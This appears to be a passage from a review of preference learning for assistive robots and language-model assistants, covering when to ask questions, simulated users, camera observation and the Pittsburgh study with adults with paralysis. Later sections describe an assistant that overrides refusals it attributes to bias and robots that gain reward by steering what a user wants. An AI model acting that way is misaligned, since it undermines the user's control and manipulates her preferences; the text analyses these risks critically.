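Everyone who taught these robots was 43 or younger, and none of the studies with robots reports a participant with a disability. Dennler and colleagues recruited students for the handovers and signals, and they acknowledge that people with limited mobility still need to test CMA-ES-IG. Such users might answer with an eye tracker, by voice or with a sip-and-puff device, which they control with their breath. Some might be unable to drag boxes into order. Each ranking requires watching three handovers, which takes at least 27 seconds, and the fourteen students spent half an hour ranking in all. Shankar and colleagues argue that even the best active preference learning demands too much interaction from users with motor impairments.

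However, the case for showing better movements is stronger for a dependent user than for a student. If the woman in the wheelchair ranks real deliveries, they are also the help she receives while the robot learns. A robot using information gain would keep bringing her drink in ways that suit her no better than randomly chosen ones. With CMA-ES-IG, the deliveries should improve as she ranks them, which may justify a somewhat less accurate estimate of her weights.

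CMA-ES-IG searches near its current guess, so early ranking mistakes could lead it to keep showing a user movements she dislikes for many rounds. The simulated users mostly confused movements of similar value, so the simulations did not test what happens when a tremor makes someone rank the worst movement first. The method also depends on every movement in its library completing the task. A handover that works for a student may fail for someone who cannot raise her arm, and her low ranking would then reflect an impairment that the robot should have taken into account before it moved.

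Questions that show the robot's progress could help people who tire easily, since Habibian and colleagues' participants answered about half as many before stopping. However, their simulations suggest that a user must remember about three questions for her understanding of the robot to improve from one question to the next. Remembering only the latest was not enough. Someone with dementia may not manage to remember three, so for her it seems better for the robot to say aloud what it has learned each time it asks a question.

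Learning features from other people's browsing would spare the user the work, but only if those people care about the same things as the user. Students choosing sounds and head movements had no reason to explore how much room a robot leaves around a wheelchair, or whether an arm approaches from a side the user can reach.

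## A household assistant that decides whether to ask or act

Ranking short clips works well for preferences about movement, such as how fast an arm should reach, but poorly for a request like making an omelette, which leaves open the ingredients, the order of the steps and where to serve it. An assistant built on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, can ask about these in ordinary language. It can also generate far more questions than anyone would want to answer, so it needs a way to choose the ones worth the user's effort.

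### A threshold for asking

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, an early method that makes the robot ask whenever more than one option looks likely enough. In the paper's example, someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. A language model lists four possible next steps, the program adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a probability. The robot keeps every option above a threshold. It acts if only one remains and asks the person to choose if several remain.

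The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that works even when the model's probabilities are inaccurate. The researchers collected 400 example situations with known right answers and noted the probability the model gave to each right answer. For a success rate of 85%, they set the threshold so that about 85% of these probabilities met it. In new situations of the same kind, the options the robot keeps should then include the right one about 85% of the time.

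In one test, a real robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes. With a target success rate of 75%, KnowNo succeeded in 74% of trials and asked for help at 58% of the steps. A simpler rule, tuned to make as many planning errors as KnowNo, asked for help at 72% of the steps. A robot that never asked for help succeeded in 38% of trials.

The guarantee holds only if the person answers correctly and the calibration examples resemble the user's home. Ren and colleagues imagine a robot collecting such examples from its user, but labelling 400 of them took between an hour and a half and four hours, which is a lot to ask of someone who tires easily. The threshold also counts all mistakes equally, even though a metal bowl in the microwave can start a fire and a doughnut in the wrong place is a nuisance.

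In *APRICOT* (Wang, Chin and colleagues, 2024), a robot that puts groceries in a refrigerator decides when to stop asking questions based on the plan it would carry out. It watches two demonstrations, and a language model writes five different preferences that would each explain both. The model then drafts yes-or-no questions that separate these candidates, and the robot asks the one with the highest information gain. It stops asking once it has a plan that scores close to the best possible under every candidate that is still likely, even if it can't tell which candidate is right.

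In 100 test cases with a simulated user, APRICOT found the right preference 58% of the time and asked 2.15 questions on average. A language model that managed its own questioning asked more than three times as many questions and was right 39% of the time. One given only the demonstrations was right 35% of the time. Wang and colleagues also tried nine scenarios with a real robot. In the hardest ones, the robot put 89% of the objects where the inferred preference required, but this test didn't measure whether that preference matched what a user wanted. The method also assumes that one of the five candidates is correct, so it can't find the user's real preference if the language model didn't propose it.

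### A belief written in words

REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning) uses the expected benefit to the user both to choose a question and to decide whether to ask it. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues present it in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* as an assistance game played through conversation. The user's hidden goal is a piece of text instead of a set of weights. At each turn, the assistant does the following:

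1. A language model writes several guesses about what the user wants. It scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation so far, and the program rescales the scores so that they sum to one.
2. The model drafts several questions. For each question, it plays a user who holds each of the guesses in turn and writes the answer that user would give.
3. After each imagined answer, it updates the belief, chooses an action and estimates how well that action would suit the user.
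4. It averages these results over the guesses and subtracts the cost of the question and the answer.
5. It asks the best question if this total is higher than the value of acting at once. Otherwise it acts.

Say the woman in the wheelchair asks the robot for something to drink, and it considers asking "Hot or cold?"

| Guess about what she wants | Score | Belief | Imagined answer | Belief after "cold" |
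|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold water | 9 | 0.60 | Cold | 0.90 |
| Hot tea | 5 | 0.33 | Hot | 0 |
| Cold juice | 1 | 0.07 | Cold | 0.10 |

Suppose the right drink is worth 1 to her, a wrong one is worth 0, and each question subtracts 0.15. Bringing water at once is worth 0.60. If the robot asks first and then brings tea or water according to her answer, it will be right 93% of the time. Subtracting 0.15 for the question leaves 0.78, so it asks. If she answers "cold", bringing water is worth 0.90. Asking "Water or juice?" would make the robot certain, but subtracting 0.15 for that question would leave only 0.85, so it brings the water.

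The scores serve the same purpose as Bayes' rule, but a language model generates them without using a formula for how people choose. The researchers could have used the probabilities the model assigns to sentences, but these change with irrelevant details such as typing errors and length.

A breakfast involves several preferences, and REVOIR can represent them in two ways. A joint belief consists of six complete profiles, each listing several preferences. A factored belief gives each preference its own probability, so the assistant can be sure about the milk and unsure about the toast. To evaluate a plan, the language model writes it out, predicts the state of the kitchen afterwards and judges how many of the likely preferences the plan would satisfy.

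### Sixteen invented people and their breakfasts

The breakfasts come from a benchmark in *ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025). It has eight tasks, such as making toast and coffee, and sixteen invented users, called personas. Each persona has about fourteen preferences, five or six of which apply to a given task. A persona may want non-dairy milk, no sugar in coffee, cereal in the bowl before the milk, or an espresso if there is a machine and pour-over coffee if there isn't.

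The assistant works entirely through text. It sees a list of rooms and furniture and has to search for the food and utensils. There are 232 movable objects in total, but some are randomly left out of each kitchen. The assistant can type commands to open a cabinet or crack an egg, for example, or it can ask the user a question. A language model with the persona's preferences in its instructions plays the user and answers in the first person.

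A small program for each preference checks whether the assistant satisfied or violated it. The score is the number of preferences satisfied divided by the number satisfied or violated. If the assistant never makes the tea, every preference about tea counts as violated, so the score measures kitchen skill as well as attention to the user. All preferences count equally, so serving ordinary milk to someone who wants non-dairy milk lowers the score no more than serving the food before the drink, although the milk mistake would be serious for a person with an allergy.

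Patel and colleagues trained an assistant for this task using Reflection-DPO. They gave one copy of a language model, the teacher, the persona's preferences and had it choose actions. A second copy, the student, was not given the preferences. Where the student would have acted differently, it drafted a question that might have led it to the teacher's action, such as one about toppings if the teacher put almonds on the cereal. If the question made the teacher's action sufficiently more probable, the question became a training example. A student trained only on the teacher's actions asked roughly one question per task and satisfied 17% of preferences, because the teacher already had the preferences and its actions included no questions to learn from.

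### Two questions instead of ten

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran REVOIR on the same tasks with the same language model, Llama 3.1 70B. The table shows the version that kept a factored belief and updated it after each answer. "Familiar" personas are the twelve used for training or as examples, and "new" personas are the other four. The groups were rotated so that every persona was new at some point.

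| Assistant | Satisfied, familiar personas | Satisfied, new personas | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| Reasons step by step, untrained | 36.1% | 36.8% | 2 |
| Reflection-DPO | 44.1% | 42.9% | 10 |
| REVOIR without examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | 2 |
| Asks before every action | 52.1% | 50.8% | 22 |
| REVOIR with examples | 58.8% | 56.0% | 2 |
| Knows the preferences | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

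REVOIR satisfied more preferences than the trained assistant while asking about a fifth as many questions, and it needed no training. But its 58.8% for familiar personas overstates its performance, because the language model's instructions contained those personas' true profiles, and it only had to work out which of the twelve it was talking to. The comparison on new personas is fairer, with REVOIR satisfying 56.0% of preferences and the trained assistant 42.9%.

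Even there, REVOIR had twelve complete profiles that the same researchers had written in the same style. Without them, it did about as well as the assistant that asked before every action, while asking one-eleventh as many questions. Seeing other people's preferences in the profiles added about six points. A real household may not resemble these profiles so closely.

The assistant that always asked did worse than one might expect because it wasted many of its questions. For instance, it asked the user whether the stove was on medium heat, which it could have checked itself. Reflection-DPO also asked more than it needed to, since its training didn't penalize questions.

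The form of the belief mattered as much as the decision rule. Joint beliefs, which are guesses about a user's whole set of preferences, were a poor way to predict individual preferences, such as those about milk or toast. With joint beliefs and no examples, REVOIR satisfied only 33% to 36% of preferences, no better than the untrained assistant that reasoned step by step.

It is less clear that two questions were enough. The researchers set REVOIR to ask a question even if it would raise expected satisfaction by only 0.05 percentage points, yet it usually stopped after two. An assistant that knew all the preferences satisfied 65.5% of them, so there was probably more to learn. REVOIR may stop too early because it looks only one question ahead, like the robots that chose pairs of movements to compare. It also can't yet mix questions and actions, so it asks everything before it starts cooking,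 whereas the simulated robot that sorted apples asked about wormy ones only when it found some.

### More reasoning, fewer questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested whether a language model that reasons at length before it replies works out for itself when to ask. They used CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions. One is about who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which has several versions with different actors. A simulated user knows which version is meant, and the assistant can ask the user before it answers.

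The researchers ran GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort, using a standard method that alternates reasoning with actions. Above the "low" setting, it asked very few questions, and its answers improved little and unevenly. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a similar trend. The researchers think the models used the extra reasoning to compose a better answer without checking whether they had understood the question. REVOIR generally gave more accurate answers than the reasoning agents built on the same models. All three models are small, so the result may not hold for the strongest ones.

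With more reasoning and no questions, Gemini scored higher than every assistant that asked questions, apparently because it handled the ambiguity by listing several films and their actors at once. The scoring did not penalize long answers. Listing is reasonable for a question about a film, since the user can ignore the extra answers, but a robot making an omelette has to choose between butter and oil.

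### Letting the user correct a mistake

An assistant can also act on its best guess and let the user correct it. REVOIR treats a correction as another source of information. It simulates what the user would say if the action were wrong and adds the value of a second attempt to the value of acting now. It sets the chance of a correction to one minus the probability of the most likely guess, which is 0.4 for the drink.

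In the film test, with Llama 3.1 8B and one of seven settings for how many words the user would tolerate, REVOIR asked 5.2 questions per conversation when its first answer was final. When the user could object, it asked 2.4 questions and received 1.2 corrections. The total of questions and corrections fell at six of the seven settings and rose slightly at the lowest. The other methods did not make this adjustment and instead asked more questions. These results are for text answers only, because ADAPT has no corrections.

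How well this suits a household depends on who has to make the corrections and what a mistake does to them. In the drink example, let a correction cost her 0.15, the same as a question, and let a wrong drink that she doesn't correct be worth nothing:

| | Bring water at once | Ask "Hot or cold?" first |
|---|---|---|
| She can't correct the robot | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| She corrects every wrong drink | 0.94 | 0.84 |
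| She manages to correct half of them | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| She corrects them all, but each one also costs her 0.5 in distress | 0.74 | 0.81 |

The robot should act first only in the second row. A user who speaks slowly, or whose hand doesn't always reach the button, belongs in the third row. The fourth row covers a robot that frightens the user or burns her by spilling hot tea on her lap. These harms remain even if she tells the robot afterwards that she wanted water and it learns from the correction.

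The assistance game can represent these differences. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues define a cost that includes the burden of receiving the wrong action, and let users set it. In the film test, however, the cost depended only on how many words the user had to read and write. REVOIR's formula for the chance of a correction is also the same for every user and every action. A robot that used it for someone unable to object would expect corrections she couldn't give and would ask her too little.

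People may not object to a robot's action even when they can. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026), a framework for robots that act without a request, includes this behavior in its simulated household. A person who finds that the robot has moved the laptop to the sofa may move it back, leave it there or give up on using it, whichever takes the least effort. If the robot counted leaving the laptop there or giving up on it as approval, it would learn to put laptops on sofas.

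It therefore seems fair for the robot to rely on corrections when a mistake is reversible and the user can object easily, in time, and with no more trouble than answering a question. Putting a cup on the wrong side of a tray usually meets these conditions. The robot should ask before feeding someone, moving her body or giving her medicine, or have settled the matter earlier, because these actions don't meet them.

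### Written rules that the user can check

Even a question that is easy to answer becomes a burden if a robot asks it every morning. One remedy is to limit how many questions the robot can ask. *PACT* (2026) tests assistants whose instructions include a daily maximum and the number of questions they have already asked that day. Another remedy is for the robot to remember the answers in a form it can use.

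*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) presents CLIPR, a system that turns a short conversation into a numbered list of rules. CLIPR looks through some typical requests for points on which people might differ, such as hot or cold drinks, and asks about those it can't settle. It then applies the rules to new requests. If its accuracy falls unusually far below its average, it checks whether the rules are the cause and may ask again. It adopts a revised rule only if its earlier decisions would have been at least as accurate under that rule.

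Thirty people aged 18 to 30 tried CLIPR and two other systems on kitchen decisions presented on a screen. In situations like those in the conversation, CLIPR chose the preferred action 84% of the time, compared with 70% for a system that kept the raw conversation instead of rules and 61% for one that learned from continual corrections. In less familiar situations, CLIPR scored 87%, which was significantly better than the 81% for the system that learned from corrections but not significantly better than the 85% for the system that kept the raw conversation. Participants found that CLIPR took less effort and was less frustrating, and all but one agreed that the rules represented their preferences.

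A user or carer can read such rules and spot errors, which is much harder with a list of weights. For instance, CLIPR makes a small error in the researchers' own example. A participant asks for no caffeine after 2 pm, but CLIPR's rule forbids it after lunch, so someone who finishes lunch at 12:30 couldn't have a coffee at 1 pm.

CLIPR needs a lot of feedback to detect its mistakes. It assumes that the user accepts or rejects every action and, after a rejection, names the correct one. It also assumes that the user's preferences don't change while it is in use. A person with little speech might manage the opening conversation with help, but not months of feedback on every cup and plate.

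### Watching instead of asking

A robot can reduce this burden by watching the user. *PARAssist*, by Aliasghari and Nejat, handles vague requests such as "help me with the laundry" by comparing what a person asks a robot to do with what she usually does alone.

Every 2.5 seconds, a model that interprets images uses the robot's camera to record where the user is and what she is doing. A second, stronger model uses some of the images to rate the task as low, medium or high on fifteen demands, including strength, bending, reaching overhead, eyesight and memory. When she asks the robot for something, the system rates that task too, as if she were going to do it herself. A simple statistical model then learns which demands distinguish the tasks she does herself from those she asks the robot to do. If she folds clothes at a table but asks the robot to fetch things from high shelves, the statistical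 model learns that she wants help with reaching.

When she makes a vague request, the stronger model proposes ten tasks based on her activities over the past week, her recent actions and the present scene. The system scores each task for relevance and for how closely its demands resemble those she usually wants help with. It multiplies the two scores and lets her choose among the top tasks. For example, a task that she normally does herself scores 0.9 for relevance but 0.2 for resemblance, which gives 0.18. It ranks below a task that requires bending, which scores 0.7 and 0.9, giving 0.63.

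Aliasghari and Nejat tested this with videos of a user at home. In each of three scenarios, the user had asked for help with one physical demand (reaching high, bending or heavy lifting) and then asked for help with the laundry. They ran each scenario ten times. In 29 of the 30 trials, at least one of the system's top two suggestions involved the scenario's demand and helped to start the washer. For the user who avoided bending, the system usually offered to pick a sock up from the floor. Without the preference score, neither of the top two suggestions involved the scenario's demand in seven of the ten reaching trials and six of the ten lifting trials.

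The suggestions took about a minute to appear. With less reasoning they took just over 20 seconds, but successful trials fell from 29 to 25. The system also missed quick actions such as pressing a button, so it could offer help with something the user had already done. The researchers tested a second version with a physical robot at a university reception desk, where members of their group played the receptionist, the students and the instructor. They have not yet done a user study.

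The user chooses before the robot moves, so a wrong guess takes a moment of her attention but doesn't spill a drink. But the method learns from a contrast that some users can't provide. The woman in the wheelchair may do too few physical tasks alone to give the robot much to compare. Someone may also carry her own laundry because she is embarrassed to ask for help, and the robot would wrongly infer that she doesn't want any.

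Watching also reduces the user's privacy. The camera can observe her every 2.5 seconds, or up to 1,440 times an hour. The robot stores images of her with the time and a description of what she was doing, and keeps a history of her activities. The second model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, runs on the company's computers, so some of the images leave her home. The receptionist version also stores transcripts of conversations with other people, and a similar robot at home would record carers and visitors who never chose to have one. The robot can justify a suggestion by saying, "Because I saw you in the laundry room two minutes ago," which tells her both why it made the offer and that it was watching.

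None of these studies measured whether users would rather be watched by a camera than answer two questions at breakfast. Privacy law limits what a robot may record, but someone who depends on the robot for her meals may feel unable to refuse the camera. A narrower system could watch only during tasks she has agreed to, keep the ratings and delete the images, but it would learn more slowly.

### What simulated users leave out

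Apart from CLIPR's thirty participants, nearly all the users in these tests were language models. REVOIR compared its simulated user with people. Nine members of the researchers' university read conversations from the film test, imagined that they had asked the question and judged whether the final answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases, including 64 of the 71 answers it judged satisfactory but only 8 of the 18 it judged unsatisfactory. Real users might therefore correct an assistant less often than the simulation suggests.

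The researchers also simulated an inattentive user, who sometimes gave replies such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR's accuracy held up well even though it did not account for such replies. But the simulated user gave them at random, while a real person is more likely to give them late in the day, after several questions, or when the question is hard to follow. REVOIR has no way to predict this.

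A simulated user in ADAPT knows all its preferences, answers at once and has instructions to stay consistent. It does not get hungry while it waits or have trouble speaking. Hyk and Saisubramanian point out that their simulations test whether a system can recover an invented profile, not whether the profile resembles a real person's preferences. The penalty for asking a question is also invented, and none of these studies measured the burden of answering for a person who finds speaking difficult.

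## Helping a person who is still finding out what they want

The simulated users in the breakfast tests knew all their preferences from the start. But someone who has never had a robot bring her a drink may not know how close she wants the robot to come, and has to find out from its deliveries. A robot that treats her early requests as settled preferences can learn the wrong preferences, and its deliveries and questions may also change what she wants.

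### Results the robot cannot see

The multi-armed bandit is a standard model of learning by trial, named after slot machines. A player chooses among several options, called arms, without knowing how well each one pays on average. She learns only from the results of her own choices. Her regret is what she loses by not always choosing the best option:

regret = sum over rounds of (average reward of the best option − average reward of the option chosen)

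Designers also use bandit algorithms to choose a robot's actions, but in the assistive multi-armed bandit of Chan and colleagues, the person is the learner. In each round she asks for an option, the robot carries out that option or a different one, and she experiences the result. The robot sees her requests but never how good the results felt.

Suppose a delivery robot can stop half a metre or a metre from its user's chair. Close deliveries go well 80% of the time and far ones 60%, but she doesn't know this. She tries each once, then always asks for the one that has gone better on average. There is a 12% chance (0.2 × 0.6) that the close delivery goes badly and the far one goes well. Her average is then zero for close deliveries and stays above zero for far ones, however many of those later fail. She never asks for a close delivery again, although on average one more delivery in five would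 go well if she did. A robot that assumes noisily rational choice sees her keep asking for a metre and becomes ever more certain that she prefers it.

### When the robot can help

If a person knows what she wants and makes only occasional mistakes, the robot can carry out whatever she has requested most often. Chan and colleagues prove that the robot's expected regret then stays below a fixed limit, however long the two work together. With a learner like the woman above, early bad luck can lead her to request a worse option, and the same rule can keep the robot choosing it.

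The robot can avoid this if she asks most often for the option that has gone best so far. It usually delivers the option she has requested most often, but at increasingly long intervals it tries each option regardless of what she asks for. After enough close deliveries, her average for them approaches 80% and she starts to request them. In the long run, the share of deliveries that use the worse option falls to zero.

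To do this, the robot has to come closer than she asked. The model includes the outcome of each delivery, but no separate penalty for overruling her. For a user who cannot move away, it would be better for the robot to suggest a close delivery and let her decide, although she may then keep refusing the option she has misjudged.

### Why a better learner can be harder to help

Suppose she repeats her request after a good delivery and switches after a bad one. This strategy, called win-stay-lose-shift, works poorly on its own because she never settles on one option. In the example, about 73% of her deliveries would go well, compared with 80% if she always chose the close one. But the robot can tell from each request whether the last delivery was good, and it can keep count. Chan and colleagues prove that when every result is either good or bad, the robot can do as well as the best possible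 player who sees the results directly.

A more careful person doesn't stop asking for close deliveries because one went badly. She does better alone, but because her request stays the same, the robot can't learn from it that the delivery went badly. Chan and colleagues also calculate that to choose wrongly at most 5% of the time among four options, the robot needs at least 0.9 bits of information from the person's requests about which option is best.

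They tested five strategies in simulations with four options and 50 rounds, training a robot to assist each one. The table compares the change in total reward from that robot with the change from a robot that assumed the person already knew the best option:

| Person's strategy | How the person chooses | Robot that models the learning | Robot that assumes she already knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | Best average so far, with a random choice one time in ten | +2.13 | −3.95 |
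| Win-stay-lose-shift | Repeats after success, switches after failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | Picks each option as often as it seems likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | Favours options that might prove good, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index | Balances learning and reward almost perfectly | −0.71 | −1.50 |

With help, win-stay-lose-shift had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the Gittins index, the best strategy without help. The Gittins index left almost nothing to improve, and help from the imperfectly trained robot made its results slightly worse. Across these strategies and some variants, regret with help tended to be lower when the first five requests revealed more about the best option (a correlation of −0.82).

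A robot trained for the wrong kind of learner could do harm. The robot trained for the Gittins index worsened the results of three of the four weaker strategies, while the one trained for epsilon-greedy helped all four. Nobody knows which strategy a particular user will follow, and Chan and colleagues tested formulas instead of people. Real users can also say "that was too close", which gives the robot information it doesn't get in the model. An assistive robot should therefore ask how a delivery went as well as what the user wants next.

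Watching without helping also has limits. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a person whose average regret shrinks towards zero. A robot can do almost as well as she does by assuming that she wants whatever she chose last. But they prove that no method can always recover how much she values the other options. The robot might learn that she likes a distance of half a metre best without learning whether a metre is nearly as good or unbearable, which it would need to know if a table blocked the closer spot.

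### Biases the user cannot describe

Other users know what they are aiming for but have biases they cannot report. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2022) describes an assistant that infers a person's reward function and biases together while advising her on a problem she has never faced. In the paper's model, she first thinks of an action herself, then chooses between it and the assistant's suggestion according to the noisily rational formula. A bias can distort the value she sees in an action or stop her from considering some actions, so a refusal may mean that the advice was bad or that she misjudged it. The assistant keeps a belief about both her reward function and her biases, and favours advice that different kinds of people would react to differently.

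In one simulation, people planned a day trip from 100 sights, and about half of them refused to add any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. In another, people ran a shop and over- or underestimated demand. The shopkeepers scored 185.5 on average with advice and 123.7 alone. An assistant that watched for ten steps and then took over scored 165.6, and one that took over knowing the true reward function scored 187.6. Assistants that inferred people's bias did significantly better than those that assumed one.

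As De Peuter and Kaski note, Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that it is not always possible to identify both a person's biases and her reward function from her behaviour. De Peuter and Kaski's assistant had more information than behaviour alone, because they told it what form the bias might take and gave it an otherwise accurate model of the person. They did not test it with a wrong model or with real people.

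Their main version only gives advice, which the person can refuse. A second version could also change the plan itself. On the day trip, it overtook the other methods after 8 interactions instead of 18, partly because it could bypass refusals that came from bias. Bypassing refusals would be dangerous in care. A woman who won't let a robot come within a metre may have a reason that its designers never considered, and a robot that attributed her refusal to bias would come closer anyway. De Peuter and Kaski warn that an assistant could exploit its model of a person's biases to weaken that person's control.

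### Preferences that react to the robot

In these models, what suits the person stays fixed while she learns or misjudges it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let what suits her change every round, but their guarantee for a person and robot that learn through practice holds only if the changes don't depend on what the two do. Wanting cold drinks in hot weather meets this condition, but growing tired of tea because the robot keeps bringing it does not.

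Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that if preferences can react to earlier rounds, no learning method can match the best fixed strategy in some games, even with unlimited computing power. Suppose the woman may want water, tea or juice but has only two signals, and only the right drink scores a point. A fixed code that used the two signals for the drinks she wanted most often would have been right at least two thirds of the time. But in every round, she and the robot have at most an even chance of getting at least one of the drinks right. If she always happens to want that drink, they fall short of the fixed code by at least 1/6 of a point per round, or 100 drinks in 600.

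Real preferences don't shift against the robot's actions this systematically, so useful help is still possible, but the proof rules out a general guarantee of it. To guarantee useful help, a designer has to assume something about how the robot's behaviour affects what the user wants.

### Asking can change the answer

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of evidence that people often form preferences while answering questions about them. For example, more people favour a medical treatment when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. People also tend to value an option more after choosing it, most often when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. New users of assistive robots are likely to have many such preferences.

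People's answers about what they prefer can change even when their goal stays the same. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught people the scoring rules of a delivery game and asked them to compare pairs of routes. Some saw each route's total score, some saw how far it fell short of the best possible play, and some saw neither. Nobody told them to use these numbers, but those who saw one shifted their choices significantly towards the routes that did better on it. In some tests, rewording the question also changed the answers.

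Some users can't say what they want until the robot has taught them something. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, asked 25 people what they wanted in a sweater, one feature at a time. Every participant needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature. People then stated a preference in 85% of cases where they had asked for examples and 75% where they had asked for an explanation. The study counted any stated preference as a success, so its results don't show whether the examples revealed a preference people already had or gave them a new one. The same uncertainty arises when a robot shows a new user two ways of handing over a glass.

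An experience can also change people's preferences, even if they didn't choose it. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a person or a chatbot, then assigned the partner at random. Only those who had preferred the chatbot rated its support as better than a person's. But five minutes with the chatbot made people more willing to choose it next time, whichever partner they had first preferred. In a separate 28-day study of 981 people, daily conversations with an AI shifted preferences from people towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal.

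These participants may have learned that the chatbot was better than they expected, as the woman might learn that close deliveries suit her. Or the conversations may have changed what they wanted from support. Both explanations predict the same later choices, so a robot that sees only choices can't tell whether it has helped a user discover her preferences or changed them.

Repeating a question can also produce a yes that the person doesn't mean. Suppose the woman doesn't want the robot to feed her, but says yes 10% of the time because she is tired or mishears. If the robot asks every day and stops at the first yes, it has a 52% chance of getting one within a week. She might defer to the robot, too, because her doctor recommended it. To avoid treating such an answer as final, the robot would have to record how firm it was. However, *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026), a review of 198 papers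 on interactive AI, found that current systems almost never distinguish tentative preferences from committed intentions.

A robot can also influence people without anyone programming it to. In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023), a simulated robot planned its actions using a model of how a person's goals, such as which tray to put an object on, change over time. It put more effort early on into making her goals match its own, because doing so reduced the effort it needed later.

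### Which preference should count

In the assistance game, θ, the person's preference, never changes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the robot's action a affect both the next state of the world and the next preference:

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

The robot can then score well either by giving her what she wants or by changing what she wants.

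Suppose a woman likes to hold her own cup, though it takes her a long time. If the robot holds it for her, she rates the day −1. After ten such days she comes to prefer it, and rates each further day +1. Days when she holds the cup herself score 0 throughout. If the robot scores each day by what she wants on that day, taking over for 30 days earns −10 + 20 = 10, so it takes over. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to which preference the robot should serve, and six of them apply here as follows:

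| Preference that counts | What the robot does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The one she starts with | Leaves the cup to her | Ignores a genuine change of mind |
| The one she has each day | Takes over | Rewards the robot for changing her |
| The one she ends with | Takes over, and counts even the first ten days as good | Ignores how she came to want it |
| The one she would have developed without the robot | Leaves the cup to her, unless illness would have changed her mind anyway | Gives up on helping her to better preferences |
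| One that someone has singled out as correct | Depends on which one | Somebody has to make that choice |
| All of them, so that no version of her is worse off than without the robot | Leaves the cup to her | May allow the robot to do nothing at all |

The other two answers are to forbid all influence, which can also leave the robot with no permitted actions, and to plan only one step ahead, which still allows influence that brings an immediate reward.

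An assistant can still influence a person even if it serves their earliest preference. Carroll and colleagues describe Derek, who wants to be a poet but would hate being one. An assistant that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

We cannot tell from the mathematics alone which changes in preference are good. Suppose instead that the robot coaches the woman to hold a cup she has stopped using. She dislikes the practice for ten days and then values it. The scores are the same as before, but many people who objected to the robot taking over would approve of the coaching. Carroll and colleagues also note that changing the story can reverse our judgement even when the model stays the same.

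Kanwal and Tran argue that changes in preference should be ones people endorse on reflection, with accurate information and protection against manipulation. This test could distinguish the two cases if the woman would welcome regaining a skill and regret losing one. But her reflection also depends on who explains the options and when. After ten days of being helped, she might sincerely endorse the help.

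It seems reasonable for the robot to follow a user's current request on small, reversible matters, such as where it stops, because she can change her request tomorrow. Changes in how much she does for herself need more care, because she may not regain an ability she stops using. She should consider these changes before the robot makes them, and someone other than the robot should explain what she might gain and lose. This is harder if she has dementia, because her preferences can fluctuate and she may not remember what she decided.

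## Three ways of asking ten adults with paralysis

Telling a robot about their preferences takes users time and effort, whether those preferences are settled or still forming. Most people who have tested ways of doing this could click, type and speak easily. Shankar and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh compared three methods with ten adults who have paralysis.

### Four minutes, six minutes and half an hour

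The seven women and three men were 45 years old on average. Each had limited use of their arms and a condition that causes paralysis, such as ALS, spinal cord injury or stroke. On the Functional Independence Measure, a clinical scale on which a higher score means needing less help, they averaged 48 out of 91 for movement and self-care and 34 out of 35 for communication and social understanding.

The researchers wanted to learn the participants' preferences for three settings of a Stretch 3, a wheeled robot with one arm: how fast it moved, how far away it stayed and how often it announced what it was doing. Participants saw the robot only in videos, filmed from above and from the user's point of view, in which it fetched things in a kitchen and set them down near the user. Shankar and colleagues cite research that found people react to videos of simple robot tasks much as they do to a robot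 in the room. They left out feeding and direct handovers, the tasks for which a video seems least likely to be a fair substitute.

Everyone used all three methods, in an order that the researchers randomized:

| Method | What participants did | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Chose a level for each setting in seven situations | 4 min 10 s |
| Pairwise comparison | Picked the better of two versions of the robot, for every possible pair | Stopped at 30 min, after about 41 of 153 pairs |
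| Free feedback | Watched the task in phases and said or typed what they thought | 6 min 16 s |

After each method, participants filled in the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a widely used workload scale. They rated how mentally demanding, physically demanding and hurried the task was, how well they did, how hard they worked and how frustrated they felt. Free feedback scored better than pairwise comparison on all six questions. The ratings for free feedback and the questionnaire were much closer. Participants found free feedback less mentally and physically demanding and thought they had done better at it, but their average ratings for effort and frustration were slightly worse.

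Shankar and colleagues attribute those two ratings to one participant, who was exhausted from doing the comparisons just before. Without that person, free feedback also scored better on effort and frustration. The explanation is plausible, but leaving out one person in ten after seeing the results can change which method looks better when the difference is small. They call the reduction in workload significant but don't report a statistical test. Six minutes of talking is probably less tiring than half an hour of comparisons, but it is unclear whether it is less tiring than the questionnaire, which was two minutes quicker.

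The researchers object to questionnaires because somebody has to write a new one for every robot and task, but that burden falls on designers, not users. Free feedback lets users raise things nobody thought to ask about, but the robot in this study had only three settings to change.

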